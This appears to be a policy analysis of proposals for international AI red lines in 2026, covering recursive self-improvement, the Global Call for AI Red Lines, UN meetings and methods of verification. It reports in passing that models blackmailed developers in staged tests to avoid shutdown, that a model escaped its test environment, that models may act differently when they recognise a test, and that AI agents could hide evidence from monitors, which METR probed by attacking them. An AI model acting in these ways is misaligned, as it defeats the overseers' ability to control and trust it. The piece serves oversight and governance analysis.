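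Their interviews, published in March 2026, showed more agreement about the danger than about the remedy. Eleven of the 25 researchers worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were at universities and five were elsewhere. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would magnify the other risks, because faster progress would bring every dangerous ability closer and leave institutions less time to adapt.

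The interviewees were split on whether red lines would help, and even supporters saw difficulties with precision, verification and timing. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

Seventeen of the interviewees described a similar path to automated research. AI first makes human researchers faster, then handles parts of a project under their direction, and finally runs the whole cycle from idea to result. The obvious place for a line is just before the last stage. One researcher at a frontier company objected that the change was much more gradual than people imagine, with no single day when someone tries self-improvement and gets it to work.

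Outsiders might also miss it. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected models that can do AI research to stay inside the companies that build them, and only a fifth expected a public release. A rule that applies at release would therefore not cover the models that matter most for this red line.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic warned publicly about recursive self-improvement. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that slowing development would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively. In September, OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026) recorded a similar warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on training at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI laboratories of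 "gambling with our lives", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026).

Three days later Dario Amodei called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei told the United Nations on 23 September that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if managed poorly. A call to slow down is not a red line, however, because it does not identify a point at which anyone must stop, and each company can decide for itself that it has already slowed down.

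China replied on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Chinese institutions do acknowledge the danger. TC260's Framework 3.0, released the same day, warns of signs of recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned that self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Beijing is more likely objecting to the source of the proposal. Its companies are some months behind, so it has reason to suspect that the leading companies are asking everyone to slow down to keep their lead.

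Also on 14 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks" (CNA, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). He wanted companies to limit AI self-improvement. In a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, Brakel supported a limit until researchers know how to make self-improvement safe (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). Brakel also urged governments to invest in ways to verify how countries use AI hardware, since a deal between China and the United States would depend on such verification.

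The most developed proposal came from civil society ten days later. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three organisations called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed. They complained that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and wanted governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent bodies can verify. An authority with legal powers would require developers to demonstrate safety, even for systems they use only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

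The proposal deals well with the interviewees' worry about secrecy but does not specify a threshold. Company limits are an uncertain starting point for setting one. If governments had adopted Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research on the day of the statement, the company would have reported crossing it on 10 November, less than seven weeks later. Negotiators would have had to choose between halting one of the world's leading developers and admitting that they had drawn the line in the wrong place.

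Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence itself rather than the steps that lead to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did people who agree on little else, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The proposal appeals to people because a voter can understand it without knowing what a training run is. But a developer can be sure that it has built a superintelligence only by testing the finished system, and by then the prohibition has failed. Supporters of a ban therefore need an earlier line as well, and self-improvement is the natural candidate because it may be the fastest route to superintelligence.

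### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's public statements show how hard it would be to tell whether a company had crossed such a line. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", the company reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

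AI's role may have grown in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely. Both statements could also be true at the same time. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by ten points a year, and people are responsible for nine of them. Two years later the easy ideas have run out, so people contribute only four points, but AI contributes six. AI is now the main source of progress, yet progress is no faster. The laboratory would have crossed a red line on AI's share of the work, but not one on acceleration.

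Acceleration is more closely tied to the danger, because it could leave regulators and safety researchers behind, but it also takes longer to detect. A company needs several months of results to distinguish a real change of pace from one unusually good model, and self-improving AI could advance a great deal in that time.

### Testing a possible wording

Beijing's wording does not work well in a laboratory where AI writes most of the code. If 88% of code changes need a human, and one of the remaining 12% or so makes the next model slightly better, an AI system has arguably improved its successor without human assistance. People would soon stop respecting a rule that a company can break with a routine correction.

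A red line should therefore not depend on who writes the code, but it could require that people keep making the few large decisions in AI development that they still make. One possible wording is "A developer must not let an AI system start or redirect a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing unless a named person has approved that run."

This wording is much clearer than "improve itself". It allows a company to use AI for all of its programming, as long as a person decides whether to train the result, and it forbids an agent from training a better version of itself without permission. The developer is responsible for complying, and an inspector could compare the computing power a company used with the approvals it recorded.

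An AI agent could get around a limit on computing for a single training run by starting a thousand small runs, each below the limit. The limit would have to apply to the total computing for all the runs that AI systems start within, say, a month. It would also need to fall over time, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with less computing. Some improvements, such as giving a model better tools or more time to work on a problem, need no training, so the rule would not cover them.

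The named person may also approve nearly everything, like the welfare official who accepts 99 recommendations in 100. An inspector could test for this too by inserting proposals with known faults. This test becomes harder if the reviewer no longer understands what the AI is proposing, which is likely in the situation the rule is meant for.

Even a careful reviewer would not control the pace of development. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to produce its next generation of models, and each generation lets it build the next in two-thirds of the time. The second takes eight months, the third takes a little over five, and the laboratory finishes seven generations within 34 months. A person could approve every run, so the laboratory would comply with the rule throughout.

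To slow this down, a law would need a speed limit like the one Amodei has proposed. If it required at least six months between generations, the laboratory would still finish the first two on schedule, but it would finish only four in the same 34 months. The limit would have no effect until progress accelerated, so it would avoid the problem of a red line that hinders useful work by coming too early. Legislators would still have to define a generation. They would also need an exception for training that repairs a dangerous fault, and a company could avoid the wait by describing almost any new model as a repair.

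## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the United Nations

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote a list of red lines but set no date for adopting it. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines and let them choose which. As of early December 2026, governments had neither agreed on a list nor opened negotiations on one.

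### What the signatories asked for

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Call on 22 September 2025, at the meeting that marked the UN's 80th anniversary. Three organisations ran it: The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

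Several signatories work for the companies that the red lines would bind, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Zhipu.ai signed as a company under its new name, Z.ai. Most of the politicians who signed have left office or sit in a parliament, so they cannot commit a government to anything, which limits their usefulness to the campaign.

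The Call runs to fewer than 250 words. In the last sentence, the signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Read literally, this gave diplomats 15 months to write the rules, find a way to check compliance and agree on penalties. In their answers to common questions, the organisers set an easier test, under which governments would only have to start work on a treaty by the deadline. Either the UN General Assembly could welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing countries could launch talks on a binding treaty.

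The organisers want any treaty to have three parts: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable ways to verify compliance, and an independent body, set up by the member countries, to oversee it. No existing international text on AI has all three. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, for example, amounts to one prohibition, with no means of verification and no oversight body.

### Ten examples

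The organisers offer ten examples of possible red lines and say that the campaign does not endorse any of them in particular.

| Subject | What the example would forbid |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
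| Impersonation | Deceiving users into believing that they are dealing with a human |
| Children | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative dealings with minors |
| Persuasion | Deploying AI that persuades better than human experts in order to manipulate large populations |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them |
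| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of them |

The organisers class the last four red lines as limits on AI behaviour, but they word each one as a ban on developing, deploying or releasing something. This is sensible because it puts the duty on a company, which a court can punish. The line on self-replication also omits the Beijing statement's phrase about human "assistance", a phrase that caused much of the dispute over the Fudan tests. It still forbids an ability that some freely downloadable models already have.

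Taken literally, the termination line would forbid all downloadable models powerful enough to escape control, because nobody can shut down every copy that strangers have downloaded. Z.ai publishes models of this kind and signed the Call, so it presumably understands the line differently. A narrower version would require whoever runs a copy to be able to stop that copy.

The word "uncontrolled" makes the red line on cyberattacks hard to apply. OpenAI could argue that its release of Astra, which had reached the Critical level, was controlled because it added extra safeguards, and a critic could disagree. The safeguards would then be judged as they already are under the company frameworks.

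The organisers also overstate how much governments and companies have already accepted. They describe the nuclear example as a principle that the United States and China have agreed on, but the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country voted for the General Assembly's wider text on nuclear command in December 2025. The organisers also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a sign that companies have begun to apply red lines, although Anthropic had deleted its promise to pause by July 2026. These errors matter because the case for a quick agreement rests partly on the claim that it would build on existing commitments.

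### Where the workshops agreed

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, with stops in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. Representatives of governments including Brazil, India, Japan and the UK took part, along with researchers from American and Asian AI companies. According to the organisers, the same six areas of risk came up every time:

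- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The organisers' claim that these areas "surfaced independently" is doubtful, because the same campaign convened all the workshops and most of the guests were people willing to spend a day discussing red lines. Their more careful phrase, "potential convergence", fits the evidence better. Mass surveillance is not among the six areas, even though it is one of the few subjects on which UNESCO's members have already accepted a written limit.

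Agreeing that an area needs a red line is also much easier than agreeing on where to draw it. For biological weapons, for example, the term "meaningful uplift" is vague.

Governments are probably closest to agreeing on a red line in children's safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists commitments that rich democracies made in 2026, under France's presidency of the G7, including coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Most countries already treat such material as a crime, and no government expects to gain an advantage over a rival by allowing it. In contrast, most countries do not treat offensive cyber capabilities as a crime, and some governments expect to gain an advantage by allowing them.

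### From New York to Geneva

The first official response from the United States, which has the most frontier developers, was hostile. Days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued in his speech there that a few rich countries or billionaires could not decide the future of AI alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and for sharing the benefits widely, but it promoted voluntary initiatives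 and prohibited nothing. The American signature is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind since September, because a government that rejects central control of AI could still sign a declaration that imposes no controls.

UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes a June warning from the UN's scientific panel that AI could do "catastrophic harm", whether by itself or in the hands of malicious people. The panel also found that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The organisers of the Call wanted the panel to write a brief setting out which red lines are technically clear and verifiable, but the brief it released in November concerns countries' capacity to build and test AI.

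That brief is still relevant to red lines. The panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English might help when asked in another language, and English-only tests would miss this.

### What the Geneva summary contains

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the campaign's best opportunity. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025 as an annual meeting open to every member state. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Guterres later noted that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. He opened the meeting by describing AI as an experiment on whole societies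 "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

The organisers of the Call wanted the Dialogue to end with a document listing clear and verifiable red lines. It ended instead with a summary by the two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists four areas where the Co-Chairs saw agreement emerging. The descriptions of these areas do not include the words "red lines" or any prohibition.

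The first area is AI's promise for development, which the Co-Chairs accept "provided its opportunities are weighed against its risks". A red line is meant to exclude that kind of weighing. The other three areas are the gap between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for governments and others to cooperate.

Panellists in Geneva said human rights should enter AI systems as "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines", according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. In the Co-Chairs' summary, human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", which would let a developer consider them and still proceed. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance,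 social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

The Co-Chairs had good reason to be cautious. They were summarising a meeting of 163 delegations, many of them new to the subject, and it would have been inaccurate to record a prohibition that some delegations rejected. But this also makes the Dialogue, as designed, a poor place to set red lines. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the next one takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, four months after the Call's deadline.

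### Türk asks the host countries

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the term on 7 September 2026, two months after Geneva and a week before he wrote to governments and AI developers. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Türk told the Human Rights Council he wanted red lines and independent verification of AI safety. He addressed the request to countries that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains.

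This group is much smaller than the UN's 193 members, and better chosen. It would include the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and the few places that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. An agreement among them could stop a frontier developer, while the other 180 or so countries would have to use their markets as leverage to do so.

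Türk also came closer than most UN officials to describing a red line. In *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being turned off is "too powerful". Escape had a real precedent in the Hugging Face breach, while the blackmail example came from staged tests in which models from more than one laboratory had tried it.

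A model that attempts blackmail or escapes is not necessarily "too powerful." Weak models can attempt blackmail when researchers put them in a suitable situation, and a model can escape because someone built the test environment carelessly, as the UN panel thought had happened in OpenAI's case. Türk's sentence would work better as a rule about conduct, which would not require anyone to measure power. If a model escaped or threatened people, the developer would have to withdraw it until outsiders had established why.

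### The General Assembly in September 2026

During the General Assembly's opening week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The most concrete text of the week, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came from Norway and Finland and was published on 21 September. In it, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, France or the UK. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed.

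The leaders want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest any group of governments has come to the Call's idea of a treaty body. But the leaders do not propose requiring a developer whose model crosses a threshold to stop while states meet. Convening states takes at least several days, and a company could finish a training run or release a model in that time.

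In his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, Guterres asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to a summary accompanying *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' speeches but wanted practical measures. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and exclude companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements. Countries could do most of this through their own laws, without a treaty.

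The Security Council met on AI the next day at France's request. AsiaOne reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do. The ban he proposed is a recognisable red line, whereas most of the governments spoke about control in general. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when the UK leads the G20 in 2027.

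China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and recommended open-source models. He warned against countries forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers that want "digital hegemony". Fu's position is easier to reconcile with a UN agreement than Washington's, because China objects mainly to being left out. But his support for open-source models would make the Call's red line on termination very hard for China to accept.

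### Guterres's framework and common baselines

On 23 November Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to apply these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. His term ends in December 2026, so the work would fall to his successor.

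Three days earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had lowered expectations for the framework. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, describing it as something countries could use to build national safety systems. There is a need for this. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

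The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", together with common ways of evaluating and verifying risks and the safeguards those risks require (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Such a baseline is closer to a Chinese bottom line than to a prohibition. In Bridgetown he had stated the general principle that the evolution of models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". He was stricter about weapons, telling the Council that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions and repeating his request for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

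One exchange in Bridgetown shows what the proposals would mean for a small country. Mottley agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency, and wanted to make this a condition of sale.

If an American company's agent broke into such a bank, Barbados might have a trained team to deal with the attack under Guterres's framework, as well as test results from countries that had already examined the model. Under the Norwegian and Finnish proposal, other governments would hear about the incident and might meet to discuss it. Neither plan would oblige the company to act immediately. Mottley's switch would cut off customers in Barbados, but it would not stop an agent running on a server in Virginia, which only the company or the American authorities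 could do. The Call's example on cyberattacks might have kept the agent off the market if somebody had classed the release as uncontrolled and had the power to forbid it.

### Measured against the deadline

| Step that the Call's organisers proposed | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The UN scientific panel sets out clear, verifiable red lines | The panel warned of catastrophic harm; its November brief was about capacity |
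| States endorse initial red lines in New Delhi (February 2026) | A general declaration with voluntary initiatives |
| The Geneva Dialogue lists red lines in an outcome document (July 2026) | Four areas of agreement, none of them a prohibition |
| The General Assembly invites negotiations, or willing ministers launch them (end of 2026) | 32 countries and the European Commission wanted to explore a new institution; Guterres asked for discussions on a framework |

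Governments have therefore fallen far short of the literal demand for operational red lines with enforcement. They were very likely to miss the easier version too. The Norwegian and Finnish text could have met the easier version if its signatories had written "negotiate" instead of "explore". The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons went a little further, but only on that subject.

The Call may still have had some effect. Within a year, the idea of an international limit on AI went from an open letter to the speeches of heads of government. The campaign's contribution to this is impossible to determine, because the Hugging Face breach and the companies' own warnings came in the same period and were probably more persuasive.

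### A deadline without a list

Critics can object that the Call asks governments to agree on red lines without specifying what those lines should be. The organisers reply that scientists and diplomats have to define the lines together, and that specialists should draft those in their own fields. Their best example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which, in a March 2026 report, began a list of ways people might misuse AI for chemical weapons.

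The reply is a fair account of how good treaties come about. Leaving the list open also let people sign who would never have agreed on a single list, from children's rights campaigners to researchers worried about human extinction. But an open list fits badly with a 15-month deadline. Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on landmines in October 1996, and they signed the treaty 14 months later, in December 1997. They could move that fast because campaigners had spent years asking for one thing, a ban on a weapon that everybody could identify.

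The organisers could have chosen a single red line for 2026 and left the other nine examples for later. A ban on AI help with biological weapons was an obvious candidate. The United States and China both belong to the treaty that bans such weapons, the subject came up at every workshop, and the head of a leading AI company asked the Security Council for such a line.

### Slower products and faster rivals

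The US administration's objection is about progress and power. At the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He told allies that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits. The Call's organisers count Vice-President JD Vance among the politicians who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with what the administration has told the UN two years in a row.

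Businesses have a milder version of the same concern. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' record of a session at the Geneva Dialogue, reports that a speaker who works with AI companies feared rules would be "already outdated" once they were final. The speaker added that innovators who hear the word "governance" think first of delay. A rule written for one type of model may fit hospitals badly, for example, because they combine large and small models from several suppliers.

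The organisers answer that red lines are the lowest common denominator among states and would not restrict safe innovation. How far that is true depends on the line. A ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction would inconvenience few people other than some biologists. A ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves would affect the daily work of every leading laboratory, since AI now writes most of their code. The American objection is therefore weak against the weapons ban but should be taken seriously against the ban on self-improvement.

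Whether a limit favours rivals depends on how negotiators design it. If the leading country scores 10 on some measure of capability and its rival scores 8, a freeze at current levels preserves the leader's advantage for as long as it lasts. A threshold of 11 that neither may pass soon stops the leader and gives the rival time to catch up. The United States therefore benefits more from a freeze, and China from a threshold. Each government has reason to be suspicious when the other proposes its preferred limit, and either limit disadvantages a country that complies while the other cheats.

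Kratsios's remarks in both years were directed more at who would govern AI than at any particular prohibition. The administration has agreed to a direct dialogue with China and sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. It might accept a narrow limit that each country enforced at home. It is much less likely to accept the third part of the Call's treaty, an independent body to oversee its implementation. The organisers have not suggested which part they would give up to get an American signature.

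### Whether the UN can move fast enough

Even Guterres concedes much of the case against the UN. In Bridgetown he said that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies. But he also insisted that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead, because it represents the whole world.

The pace of AI development supports the critics. To explain why they chose 2026, the Call's organisers cite a forecast in which the median expert expected AI to be able to replicate and spread across the internet by itself in 2027. Palisade Research's experiment in May 2026 came fairly close to that, and no government had yet drafted a red line.

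The organisers reply that states concluded the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that the Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These precedents are good evidence that rivals can agree, but some of the organisers' other examples support the critics' case. The High Seas Treaty took nearly 20 years from the first UN discussions. The General Assembly's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding and passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

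The organisers could also bypass the UN by forming a coalition of willing countries, which is how the landmine treaty came about. That treaty led to the removal of a great many mines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, because dozens of the countries that joined had been making or laying them. In frontier AI, however, nearly all the companies that could cross a red line are American or Chinese. A coalition of the 32 countries that support the Norwegian and Finnish text could negotiate quickly, but it would need another way to influence those companies. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested one in a video message to Bridgetown, arguing that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

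## How a crossing could be detected

Every proposal for a treaty body or a coalition assumes that someone can tell when a developer has crossed a line. Outsiders can look for evidence in the model's behaviour, inside the company that builds it, and in the data centres where training takes place, but none of these sources covers every kind of line.

| Kind of line | Testing the model | Inspecting the developer | Monitoring chips and data centres |
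|---|---|---|---|
| Use line, such as no social scoring | Rarely, because the violation depends on what the user does | Only if inspectors also visit the organisation that uses the system | No |
| Behaviour line, such as no unauthorised copying | Can prove a violation, but never rule one out | Yes, if the company's logs are complete | No |
| Capability threshold | Yes, if the tests are hard enough | Yes, including for unreleased models | Only as a rough guide |
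| Limit on development | Too late, because the model already exists | Yes, at sites the inspectors know about | Yes, if the forbidden project is large |

### What a clean test result proves

Testers check a behaviour line by repeatedly putting a model in situations where it could cross the line and counting how often it does. One violation shows that the model can cross it, but a series of trials without a violation is much weaker evidence that it can't.

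If the model crosses the line with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that limit still allows up to 10,000 violations a day. Testers would need 30 million clean trials to lower it to one violation a day.

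The figure of 10,000 assumes that every use gives the model an opportunity to cross the line. If only one use in 10,000 does, the same test result allows one violation a day. That rate would be trivial if the violations were insults, but far too high if they were usable instructions for a pathogen.

In other ways the formula understates the risk. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 scenarios, they may have closer to 30 independent trials, for which the formula gives 3/30, or 10%. Some users also search for failures on purpose, and at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 different approaches has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, recorded more signs of such recognition than before.

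Capability tests have a different weakness, since a model may fail them because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Also, once every new model scores nearly 100% on a test, the scores no longer show which models are more dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

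One remedy is to combine many tests into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, then used simulated data to test whether the scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Under realistic conditions, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the simulated data contained no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. On real data, it found that progress had sped up 1.95 times in 2024, just short of the twofold increase needed to count as an acceleration. A regulator could use such a tool to decide when to investigate a company, but should not halt a company's work based on the result.

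### Assessors inside the companies

An inspector can learn things that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as which unreleased models the staff are using or who approved a training run. Inspection is therefore the best way to check whether a company follows its own thresholds and complies with any rule that a named person must approve large training runs.

In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a team from the evaluation group METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six work in Anthropic's offices on company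 equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In mid-November 2026 it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

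In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing methods for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of a limit on self-improvement, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word for what the evidence shows.

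METR was not certain either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. If a line on self-improvement is vague, access to a company's secrets will not settle whether the company has crossed it.

In May, even before it had employee-like access, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

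Gyges (2026) doubts that this is enough, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that some of those employees also use. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

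METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic partly answers the objection that evaluators are too close to the companies they assess. The objection that they lack authority is stronger. Dario Amodei has called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Until a law gives assessors a similar right to stay, an AI company can end an inspection before it crosses a red line.

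Inspectors also depend on the company's own records, particularly for behaviour lines. If an agent copied itself to another server, the evidence would probably be in a log. METR staff have twice spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their agents, and they found new vulnerabilities both times. One test, at Anthropic, was published in March 2026, and the other, at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, was published in October. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so the logs need protection from the agents they record.

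If inspectors check 100 of a company's 10,000 training jobs at random and find no violations, up to about 3% of the jobs, or 300, could still break the rule. Random checks are good at exposing frequent violations but will usually miss a single secret run.

The largest gap is in which developers get inspected. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but no Chinese developer took part. METR has assessed Chinese models without the companies' involvement, so it did not see how the companies train them or use them internally.

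### Why a limit on computing power erodes

A government can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Regulators therefore often define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual threshold is 10²⁶.

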